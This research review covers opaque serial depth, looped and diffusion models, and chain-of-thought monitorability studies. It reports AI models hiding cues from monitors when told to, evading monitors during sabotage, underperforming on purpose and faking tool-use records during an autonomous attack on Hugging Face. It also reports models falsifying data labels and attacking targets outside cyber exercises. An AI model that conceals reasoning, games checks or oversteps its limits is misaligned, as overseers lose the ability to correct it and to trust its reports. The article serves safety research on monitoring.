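The figures depend on what a single gate may do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a paper from Redwood Research, allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can multiply, add and remove negative values together. Their rule of thumb for an ordinary transformer is

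$$\text{depth} \approx L \,\big(4 \lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the hidden state and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and room for 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A more careful count by Redwood Research gives 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 in the table. Depths are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them. Under either method, running all the layers twice would roughly double the result. That does not make every looped model unusually deep, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once.

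Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran their program on a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active per token. Its depth was 4,096, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones. But the dense model they compared it with, Gemma 3 12B, has 48 layers, while the mixture-of-experts design has 28. They also used a much shorter text for the mixture-of-experts design, though by their formula this accounts for only about 130 levels of the difference in depth.

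Newer figures show the opposite. With the same program, Engels and colleagues got 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. The selected experts run in parallel, so expert routing doesn't itself require a long chain of sequential steps. Both differences probably come from other design choices and from how the program handles particular code.

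All these numbers are upper bounds, because the analyst finds one circuit that does the job and a shallower one may exist. More importantly, depth limits what a network could compute but does not measure what it actually computes. The program calculates depth from the design alone, so a model with random parameters has the same depth as a trained one. Most of the levels add up products, so a depth of 4,490 does not mean 4,490 steps of reasoning. The models in *Physics of Language Models* often failed to combine two facts in one pass, although their depth would allow far more than two lookups.

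Depth can also include steps that have nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers in every layer. According to Redwood Research, these steps account for 12,200 levels of the model's depth, although they use no learned parameters and could not hold a plan. The group considers this a flaw in its definition of depth.

### DiffusionGemma and the question of what is readable

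How much unwritten reasoning we measure in Google's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on which points in its computation the analyst treats as readable. The model fills a canvas of 256 tokens at once, rather than writing one token after another. It starts from random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times. Each revision passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

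If nobody can read the blends, all 48 revisions form one opaque chain. Engels and colleagues calculated its depth as 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If people can read the blends, the chain breaks after every revision, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which reduces the depth with unreadable blends to about a third of the maximum, but this is still much larger than the depth with readable blends.

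To find out which conclusion is right, the team cut each blend down to its most likely tokens. Keeping only the top eight, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not lower scores on coding, mathematics and science tests. In answers to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled the final token at the same position or within ten positions of it, even in the earliest revisions. Most of the blend therefore seems to consist of guesses about the coming text.

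This is good but not conclusive evidence for the lower figure. The reduced blends keep the exact proportions of the remaining tokens, so a plain list of words would omit some of the information passed from one revision to the next. The average scores didn't change, but the discarded part could still have mattered on individual problems.

The lower figure also assumes that an overseer records the intermediate states. In one test, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of a final digit 3. In some attempts it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers, then replaced it with "Gold". Anyone reading only the finished text would miss a step the answer depended on.

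On monitorability tests, monitors did about as well with DiffusionGemma's finished text as with Gemma 4's. But DiffusionGemma's answers in those tests ran over many canvases, and it passes only finished text from one canvas to the next, as an ordinary model does. The tests therefore provide little evidence about how much reasoning it could do within one canvas without that reasoning appearing in the finished text.

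### Sharing stored attention states between passes

The depth of a looped model can also grow in a way that isn't reflected in the number of passes. For each token, every attention layer stores two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens read. In an ordinary transformer, a layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. In a standard looped model, pass 3 reads only what pass 3 stored. A chain of steps can therefore continue at a later token or in a later pass but can't return to an earlier pass, so the number of passes limits its length however long the text becomes.

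If a model keeps a separate store for every pass, looping eight times takes eight times as much memory for storage as running the same layers once (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026). Passes can share storage to save memory. Huginn, introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), gives each token a fixed number of memory slots and overwrites the oldest when all are full. With 16 slots, pass 17 overwrites what pass 1 stored.

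The next token's early passes then read the results of the previous token's late passes, so the chain can continue from one token to the next. In a model with eight passes and four slots, for example, pass 8 overwrites what pass 4 stored. When the next token reaches pass 4, it reads the result of the previous token's pass 8 and builds on it for four more passes. Each new token can therefore lengthen the chain by four passes, so after 100 tokens it can be 8 + 99 × 4 = 404 passes long, although no token received more than eight. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of such designs as growing in proportion to the length of the text. The model would still write tokens, but the chain would no longer depend on their content.

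Sharing of this kind works in practice. Huginn did no worse on a conversation test with only four slots than with a full store. In the memory-saving test on Ouro, which kept only the last pass's states, early passes could also read late results, and accuracy did not fall. Neither finding shows that a model uses the extra path to reason. Training normally processes all the tokens of a text together, pass by pass, so late results from earlier tokens do not yet exist when the early passes run. A model trained that way has had little chance to learn to use those results, but a developer could train one to do so.

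To bound hidden reasoning, an overseer therefore needs to know both how many passes the model makes per token and how the software shares stored states. OpenAI's statement that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's would be far more informative if it covered a whole generated text rather than a single token.

### A definition that companies could report

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues try to fix the rule in advance, so that companies can report comparable figures. For them, a point in the computation counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

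- Training first taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with a clear function.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training does not adjust the model by tracing errors back through the token, which would treat the token as one more hidden state.

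The rule excludes Coconut, a method from Meta that feeds the final hidden state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A model that took 1,000 such steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single forward pass. The rule also excludes invented tokens with no link to human language, as well as DiffusionGemma's blends. DiffusionGemma therefore counts as a deep model here, regardless of what Engels and colleagues found about the content of the blends.

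A company can work out the figure before training, but it leaves out much of what training does. For example, a model's depth stays the same even if its chain of thought turns into gibberish. Redwood Research considered requiring legible text but weakly opposes it, because developers would then have a reason to train the reasoning to look clean, which could make it more misleading.

The measure is better at detecting large design changes. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Redwood Research estimates that with ordinary scaling, depth grows by about 22% a year and takes three to four years to double. Running the layers twice would double it at once. Depth is less useful for groups of models that exchange hidden states instead of text. If each model already has a long opaque chain, connecting them may barely lengthen it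 while greatly increasing the total amount of unreadable computation.

### Proposals for disclosure and their costs

In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to publish the rough spread of depths across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes, so that outsiders learn about a design change before it reaches customers. To keep the figures comparable, a company could give each depth as a multiple of the depth of a known open-weight model, calculated the same way.

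In addition to depth, the proposal relies on evidence about how well monitors can follow models' reasoning. Companies would share this evidence, perhaps every six months, and outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own tests. In one suggested test, a model has to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without a monitor noticing. Testers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Each company would also publish a policy on which designs it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

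Redwood Research accepts that this would reveal some trade secrets but argues that the public interest justifies it. To limit the exposure, it suggests that outside evaluators verify the figures by interviewing employees, with a channel for whistleblowers, instead of inspecting the design. Interviews are easier for companies to accept but are a weaker check, because an employee who overlooks a shared memory slot could honestly report a depth that is far too low.

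The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, recommends a preference instead of a reporting duty. It says that, "all else equal", developers should choose architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work until other methods of interpreting models give as much insight, though other considerations may override this. Korbak and colleagues similarly worry that firm commitments could rule out a training method that damages the chain of thought but makes the model safer overall.

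Developers consider these architectures because they hope for better performance, so other things are rarely equal. Huginn's developers trained a version without the loop on the same 180 billion tokens. On a test of school mathematics, the looped version solved about 9% of the problems and the version without the loop about 2%, although 32 passes also take far more computation per token. A developer would have to decide how much oversight to give up for a gain like that, and the brief gives no threshold for deciding.

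## Testing whether extra depth makes written reasoning less revealing

To test whether a deeper model leaves more of its reasoning unwritten, researchers have to change the depth and compare the resulting text. Outsiders can do this with a few small open-weight models, but for frontier models they depend on what the developer measures and publishes.

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran the most direct test so far. They used the reasoning versions of Ouro, the only open-weight family they knew of that reasons well in text and lets the user change the number of passes.

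### A score for how much the reasoning reveals

Each test question comes in two versions, one with a cue and one without. In five of the eight tasks (logic, science, engineering, health, and safety), the cue is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (law, knowledge, and preference), it is information that should affect the answer, such as the user's liking for mornings that require little thought. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, acts as the monitor and flags any chain of thought that openly relies on the cue.

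The monitor does not need to flag every correct answer, because the model would have got some of them right without help. Write $s_1$ for the success rate with the cue and $s_0$ for the rate without it. The cue must then account for at least this share of the successes:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_0}{s_1}$$

If the monitor flags a share $F$ of the successful runs with the cue, the monitorability score is

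$$\min\left(\frac{F}{R},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with the cue and 20% without it. The required flag rate is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. A monitor that flags 60% of the successes scores 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and one that flags 75% or more gets the full score of 1.

The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would also get 1. The score is also imprecise for any single question, because Wang and colleagues ran each version of a question only four times, so success rates could only be multiples of 25%. They kept only the questions where the cue raised the success rate. Some will have passed that filter by luck, which makes $R$ too high and the score too low. This bias should matter less for comparisons between depths, because those use only questions where the cue helped at every depth.

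### Running Ouro with four, six and eight passes

Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of Ouro under three conditions. In one, the model got the cue and no further instruction. In another, they told it not to reveal that the cue had influenced its answer. In the last, they told it that a monitor was looking for signs of the cue and that it should avoid detection. These are the scores in percent at four and eight passes for the first two conditions, with a monitor that saw only the reasoning:

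| Task | 1.4B, no instruction | 1.4B, told to conceal | 2.6B, no instruction | 2.6B, told to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.3 → 64.6 | 77.9 → 41.8 | 73.2 → 71.0 | 73.6 → 57.9 |
| Science | 49.5 → 32.8 | 40.8 → 23.6 | 66.2 → 50.0 | 52.2 → 43.8 |
| Engineering | 70.5 → 63.5 | 54.4 → 43.6 | 55.8 → 56.2 | 47.1 → 43.1 |
| Health | 36.1 → 58.8 | 39.4 → 59.3 | 55.5 → 61.9 | 39.3 → 32.9 |
| Safety | 38.0 → 30.7 | 10.0 → 9.0 | 28.5 → 38.5 | 19.7 → 19.7 |
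| Law | 99.4 → 100 | 93.2 → 94.6 | 99.8 → 99.4 | 92.8 → 90.3 |
| Knowledge | 99.5 → 99.5 | 92.2 → 89.1 | 98.8 → 98.2 | 93.9 → 92.0 |
| Preference | 100 → 100 | 99.1 → 99.1 | 99.7 → 99.7 | 95.8 → 97.2 |

When the models were told to conceal the cue, scores fell on logic, science and engineering for both model sizes. The warning about a monitor had a similar effect. Scores on the other five tasks did not fall consistently, and the smaller model's score on health questions rose by about 20 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that extra passes can make reasoning less revealing on some tasks when a model is under pressure to hide something.

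Logic fits that description best. The smaller model's score fell by 36 points with the instruction to conceal and by 11 without it. Science fits less well, because both models' scores fell by 16 or 17 points even without the instruction. Extra passes therefore seem to have changed how the models normally write when answering science questions, as well as how well they hide something on request.

Changes in ability or length don't easily explain the fall in the smaller model's score on logic. At eight passes it solved 13% of the logic problems without the cue and 49% with the cue and the instruction to conceal. Most of its correct answers therefore still depended on the cue, although its reasoning revealed this much less often. It also wrote slightly more than before. The larger model wrote 16% less on the same task, so shorter text might explain part of its smaller fall. Across all tasks,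 models and concealment conditions, changes in length and success rate correlated only weakly with changes in the score, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

In one example, the problem was to match five chapter titles to five students, and the user's guess was correct. With four passes, the model kept returning to the guess and asked how to reach the answer "without relying on their guess". With six, it used the guess to check its own work. With eight, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess. Wang and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the pattern, so it doesn't show how common it is.

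They found no link between a task's difficulty and the size of the fall. However, the three tasks where scores fell all involved long reasoning. With four passes and the instruction to conceal, the models averaged between 6,400 and 10,300 tokens on these tasks, compared with fewer than 2,400 on each of the other five. A long solution may give a model more opportunity to write a derivation that looks independent of the cue. With only eight tasks, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

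A bigger limitation is that six and eight passes both exceed the four Ouro was trained for, so the falls in score may partly come from running the model outside its training conditions. In the larger model, scores under concealment rose slightly on all three tasks between four and six passes and fell only at eight, which doesn't fit a steady effect of depth. Wang and colleagues didn't test the models with two passes because they often repeated themselves at that setting. The results therefore don't show whether Ouro's reasoning becomes less revealing within the range its developers intended, or what a model trained from the start with eight passes would do.

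The monitor's score fell less when it saw the final answer as well as the reasoning. For the smaller model on logic, under the instruction to conceal, it fell from 77.9% to 59.7%, about half the drop of the monitor that saw only the reasoning. The answer alone was a poor substitute for the reasoning. On preference questions with no instruction, the answer-only monitor's score for the smaller model fell from 46.2% to 2.6%. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, the model's answers had shrunk to a single letter, while its reasoning still discussed the user's preference openly.

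### Looped and ordinary models side by side

To see whether looping itself makes a difference, Wang and colleagues compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always makes two passes, with six ordinary models. They chose two that resembled it in parameter count, two in number of stored layers and two in number of layers run. The figures are averages over the eight tasks:

| Condition | Nanbeige4.2-3B | Six ordinary models |
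|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 81.4% | 66.1–76.9% |
| Told to conceal | 78.8% | 66.2–79.3% |
| Told to evade a monitor | 95.2% | 79.1–93.5% |

The comparison found no sign that the looped model, Nanbeige, reveals less in its written reasoning. But Nanbeige runs only 44 layers in total, within the ordinary models' range of 24 to 47, so the comparison provides little evidence about much deeper designs. It also includes only one looped model, and the seven models differ in their training data and abilities.

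Telling these models to evade a monitor raised the average score of all seven. Qwen3.5-4B went from 70.3% to 90.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models discussed their attempt to hide the cue in the text the monitor was reading. If so, a high score in this condition shows that a model is bad at hiding, and that could change quickly once models learn to control what they write.

A September 2026 post by Nick Kuhn, Alek Westover and a co-author reports a contrasting result in its title, *Deep recurrent models are less robustly CoT-monitorable than normal CoT models in a setting*. According to Wang and colleagues, the post studied looped models through post-training, the training that follows a model's main phase of learning from text. Wang and colleagues did no training and changed only the prompts and the number of passes. The two results are compatible, because further training could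 teach a model to use its extra depth in ways that prompts do not bring out. A developer who tests a looped model only with prompts might therefore underestimate what it would do after more training.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's design

The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026), the technique applies to only part of the network, and OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors.

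Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that this does not confirm a looped design, since a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit that description. If the statement covers everything a model computes between readable tokens, it rules out the most worrying designs, in which a model could make hundreds of passes before writing anything.

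Before this reply, several researchers had reacted with alarm. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 commentary, collects many of their statements. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the design "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt accepted that the amount of hidden computation seemed limited and that Astra probably still needed written reasoning for much of its work, but worried more that a company could next scale the technique up until a model does nearly all its reasoning internally. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, likewise said that OpenAI could now choose to increase the number of passes massively.

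Greenblatt's main evidence of the harm this would do was an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Greenblatt took part in an outside investigation that relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what they had done. The models had also faked records of their own tool use. Greenblatt argued that if they had been able to do more reasoning without writing it down, they could have built a false account that investigators would have struggled to see through.

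Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's reply. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the report "very bad if true" but now described the change as a minor increase in depth. Others still worried about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the same group, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and asked for an industry standard. People on both sides had co-written the 2025 position paper that called for preserving readable reasoning (TNW, 2026).

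The pressure to add more passes depends on how much computing power looping saves, and estimates vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. Raschka describes a stricter comparison, in which the looped and ordinary models had about the same number of parameters, computation per token and memory for stored attention states. In that comparison, looping saved an estimated 7–18% of training compute. Nanbeige's developers also found that using more than two passes brought only small gains and made training less stable. No public result shows whether this holds for frontier models, but if it does, companies have less reason to keep adding passes than the critics fear.

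### What OpenAI measured

Whatever its design, Astra's reasoning is less informative than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* had found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" from previous models.

Part of the decrease appears without any pressure on the model. In tests where a monitor has to infer something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, monitors did worse with Astra than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because Astra writes less. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but those that saw everything generally did worse, so the more revealing actions did not make up for the less revealing reasoning.

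Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to write its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to do things like avoid certain words or alternate between capital and small letters. In chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra before its release, used its own method and found a similar increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

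The institute's other main result is more directly relevant to depth. The institute gave models competition mathematics problems and allowed no written reasoning. It then estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the problems that the model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Even if the true value is half as high, Astra can do far more than Sol without written reasoning.

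When OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and hide it, Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors more often than Sol did. A sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught almost all the sabotage, but OpenAI's everyday alarm system sometimes underrated its urgency. Deliberate underperformance on a test is harder to catch because it leaves no incriminating action, and OpenAI concludes that it probably could not detect this reliably.

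OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a scheming model, like the coding agent in the earlier example, can write down the harmless part of its work and leave out only the scheming. OpenAI's test did not cover such cases. Its secret task was to solve hard mathematics problems, so all the reasoning was incriminating.

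### Better behaviour that is harder to check

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it also found the model better aligned, meaning more inclined to stay within the limits that users and developers set. In a simulation based on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Milder flags appeared in 13.6% of tasks for Astra, down from 19.5% for Sol.

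A monitor produced these flags, so a model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer of them without behaving better. That is unlikely to explain the results for serious cases, such as deleting data or switching off monitoring systems, because those actions are visible without the reasoning. It could explain some of the fall in milder flags, such as those for deception and concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning is often the best evidence.

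Astra's reasoning suggested awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which also complicates the comparison. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check catches only awareness that a model writes down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo considers this weak evidence of better alignment, because Astra mentioned being evaluated so often and the testing period was short.

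Astra also still misbehaves in some settings. The UK AI Security Institute simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly put it off limits. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected these results. Even so, they give little support for relying on alignment alone while monitoring gets weaker.

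### Whether looping caused the decline

Raschka thinks the shorter reasoning more plausibly comes from greater ability than from looping. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which more capable models tended to have lower monitorability scores, which supports part of this view.

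Fewer mistakes would explain shorter reasoning but not everything that OpenAI saw. In one test, testers asked Astra to carry out a forbidden attack, and it wrote much less reasoning while doing so if it had been told that a monitor would read it. Greater efficiency alone would not explain why telling Astra about the monitor had this effect. Greater ability still could, if it made the model better at controlling what it writes.

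*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for ability alone to explain. By its account, the trend in earlier models would have predicted a time horizon without written reasoning of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. It suggests several possible causes besides looping. For example, training may have put accidental pressure on the chain of thought, or the training text may now contain many descriptions of how companies monitor their models.

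The gap justifies looking for another cause, but it is weak evidence that one exists. The expected range is one commentator's reading of a trend, and the measured value may be too high. A sudden jump in ability could also produce a sudden drop in monitorability, and Astra did make such a jump on ARC-AGI-3, a test built around logic puzzles. It scored 99.9%, while Sol had scored 7.8%.

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning, but it makes no such statement about the model's greater ability to work without writing. It also reports that the two have risen together. The architecture could therefore have contributed indirectly, if extra depth helped Astra do more without writing and that in turn made its reasoning easier for it to control. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 position paper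 and now at OpenAI, went further than the card and attributed the whole drop in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the reasoning.

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives the company's fullest explanation. OpenAI's main method for checking whether a model's values hold up in new situations has been to reward the results of its reasoning without supervising the reasoning itself. Training then gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions in that text. Pachocki says this method is becoming less reliable for three reasons:

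- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line around the reasoning they want to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the main phase of learning from text, has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

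Looping is not on the list, but extra depth would also have the effect described in the last reason, so the explanation doesn't rule out that looping contributes. To separate the two, someone would have to train a looped and an ordinary model on the same data to about the same ability and compare their reasoning. OpenAI could also run Astra with fewer passes, if its design allows that, much as Wang and colleagues ran Ouro with more.

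The closest published experiment that Raschka describes used a different kind of feedback, which passes a model's final hidden state for one token into the computation of the next. With this feedback, a model with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems with no loss of accuracy, but the effect disappeared after further training to follow instructions. The researchers did not compare the feedback with adding layers, and they did not test whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful.

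If looping caused the decline, a developer could reverse it by choosing another design. If ability caused it, every company's models will become harder to monitor as they improve, and an agreement to avoid looped models would not prevent this. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this the worst case and doubts that monitoring of written reasoning would then last another year without efforts to improve it. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress, and hopes to combine reading chains of thought with monitors that have direct access to a model's internal states. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but the system card does not specify the limit.

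## Interpreting the length of written reasoning

Monitors learn less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's largely because Astra writes less of it, so length matters to an overseer. Length might also be a signal itself, if a model that writes 20,000 tokens about a simple request is probably doing something the user didn't ask for. The evidence for these two claims is very different, and a long text can contain a lot of useful information even when its length isn't a signal of anything.

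### What determines how much a model writes

At every step, a reasoning model assigns a probability to a marker that ends the reasoning. The reasoning stops when the software picks that marker as the next token or the model reaches a limit. Training affects when the marker becomes likely. In reinforcement learning, if longer attempts succeed more often, reasoning grows longer even if no one asked for that.

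Developers can encourage shorter reasoning by adding a length penalty during training. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and every 1,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.05. Another 2,000 tokens then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. Text that would help only a monitor lowers the reward, so training tends to remove it. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with a penalty that took difficulty into account. Its average output on mathematics fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, and its accuracy rose from 14.5% to 15.5%.

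Users and operators can change the length of a model's reasoning through effort settings. In tests by Du and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 4,692 tokens per problem at medium effort and 13,271 at extra-high effort, and its accuracy rose from 86% to 90%. These counts include the final answer. Some services offer a token budget instead of named levels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, accepts budgets from 128 to 32,768 tokens.

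The same effort level can mean different things in different models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra writes substantially less reasoning than Sol when both are set to medium effort. Reasoning length also varies widely between companies' models. In *OckBench*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting averaged 83,585 tokens, 26 times as many as GPT-5.4 at medium effort, with almost the same accuracy. A raw token count may therefore depend more on the model and its settings than on the request.

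### Tasks where length follows difficulty

Length is easiest to interpret on tasks where theory gives a minimum for how much a model must write. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised language model that can carry only a fixed amount of information from earlier text to later text at each step. They proved that on three tasks, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to input size. Two of these tasks are checking whether a string of zeros and ones contains more ones than zeros, and checking whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points.

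The proof shows that if the model writes too little, there will be two inputs with different answers that the model can't distinguish at any step. It must then give both the same answer, so one answer is wrong. The model needs the extra tokens to move enough information through a narrow channel. It doesn't need them for serial depth, since a parallel computer can count ones in a few rounds.

The team then tested GPT-5.2 on inputs with size settings from 5 to 101. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance. At every other effort setting, it was almost always right, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly linearly with input size. On easier tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, it used far fewer reasoning tokens, and the number often levelled off as inputs grew.

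On a task like this, a long series of correct answers with hardly any written reasoning would be worth investigating. The model might have had access to leaked answers, or it might be a newer model that can do more without writing out its reasoning.

An unusually high count is harder to interpret because the proof sets only a minimum, and models write well above it. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning and asked it to reason in its answer. 200 words were then enough for near-perfect accuracy on two of the tasks, even at the largest size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens at that size on two of the three tasks.

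No such proof exists for ordinary problems, but the relation often holds on average. On the 200 mathematics, coding and science problems in *OckBench*, OpenAI models in nine settings wrote more on problems with a lower share of correct answers, though length varied widely on problems they rarely solved. Gemini 3 Pro instead wrote about 20,000 tokens on most problems, whatever their difficulty.

Du and colleagues kept the problems on which models' reasoning lengths differed most and dropped those that nearly every model or almost no model solved. The variation they report is therefore larger than usual, and their results provide little evidence about the simple requests where a long chain of thought would look most suspicious.

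### Puzzles and mazes where it misleads

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, gave four models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the average number of tokens, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Trivial | Easy for people | Normal for people | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (84%) | 10,180 (70%) | 17,274 (58%) | 19,862 (6%) |
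| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 (70%) | 19,033 (45%) | 23,104 (21%) | 23,609 (0%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77%) | 20,633 (53%) | 27,038 (45%) | 36,787 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77%) | 29,714 (56%) | 43,751 (41%) | 61,307 (1%) |

Average length rises with difficulty in every row, but in two of them it nearly stops rising when the puzzles become too hard. Between the last two difficulty levels, GPT-5 wrote only 15% more while its accuracy fell from 58% to 6%. An overseer who saw only the length could barely distinguish puzzles GPT-5 usually solves from those it almost never solves.

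Berdoz and colleagues also asked whether longer reasoning is less focused. They turned the reasoning of open-weight models into graphs, in which each point is a claim about the puzzle and each link shows that one claim supports another. They then measured efficiency as

$$\eta = \frac{\log |V| - H}{\log |V| - \log |C^*|}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph, $|C^*|$ is the number needed to state the solution, and $H$ is the entropy of the flow of support through the graph. Suppose a model makes 16 claims about a puzzle whose solution takes 4 to state. If the support spreads evenly over all 16, the efficiency is 0. If it is as concentrated as an even spread over 8 claims, the efficiency is 0.5, and for 4 claims it is 1.

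Efficiency had no significant correlation with token count. Longer reasoning mostly contained more checking of a solution relative to the work of finding it. A long chain of thought could therefore come from a model that wandered or from one that worked directly and then checked its answer several times. A language model identified the links between claims, and its errors could have hidden a weak correlation, but probably not a strong one.

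In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) use mazes to test the link between length and difficulty more strictly. They trained a model with about 380 million parameters to imitate the written steps of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path. The known number of steps A* takes on each maze gives an exact measure of difficulty. The 500,000 training mazes all came from one generating method.

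The model solved 80% of new mazes generated by the same method, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the number of steps that A* needed. On mazes with a different structure, this relation disappeared. The model solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, where any direct route to the goal works, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data more than how hard it is. Their results support this for a small model that learned by copying, but are weaker evidence about commercial models, which train on far more varied material and learn partly from rewards for correct answers. Their model also failed on 95% of the open grids, so the results there mix the effect of distance from the training data with the effect of failing to solve the problem. A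 model may keep writing because it never reaches an answer, which would also fit the wide variation that Du and colleagues saw on rarely solved problems.

### Why averages can hold while single readings mislead

These results are compatible if we distinguish averages from individual runs. Suppose a model writes a median of 4,000 tokens on easy puzzles and 8,000 on hard ones, and about two-thirds of the runs in each group fall between half and twice the median. If the logarithm of length follows a bell curve in each group, an easy run will be longer than a hard one about 24% of the time, so length would detect hard puzzles with an AUROC of about 0.76. The average over 50 easy runs would almost never exceed the average over 50 hard ones.

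If a kind of problem was rare in training, even the average length of reasoning may reflect how unfamiliar the problem is. An overseer can therefore use length to compare large groups of similar requests, but should read a single long chain of thought before concluding anything from it.

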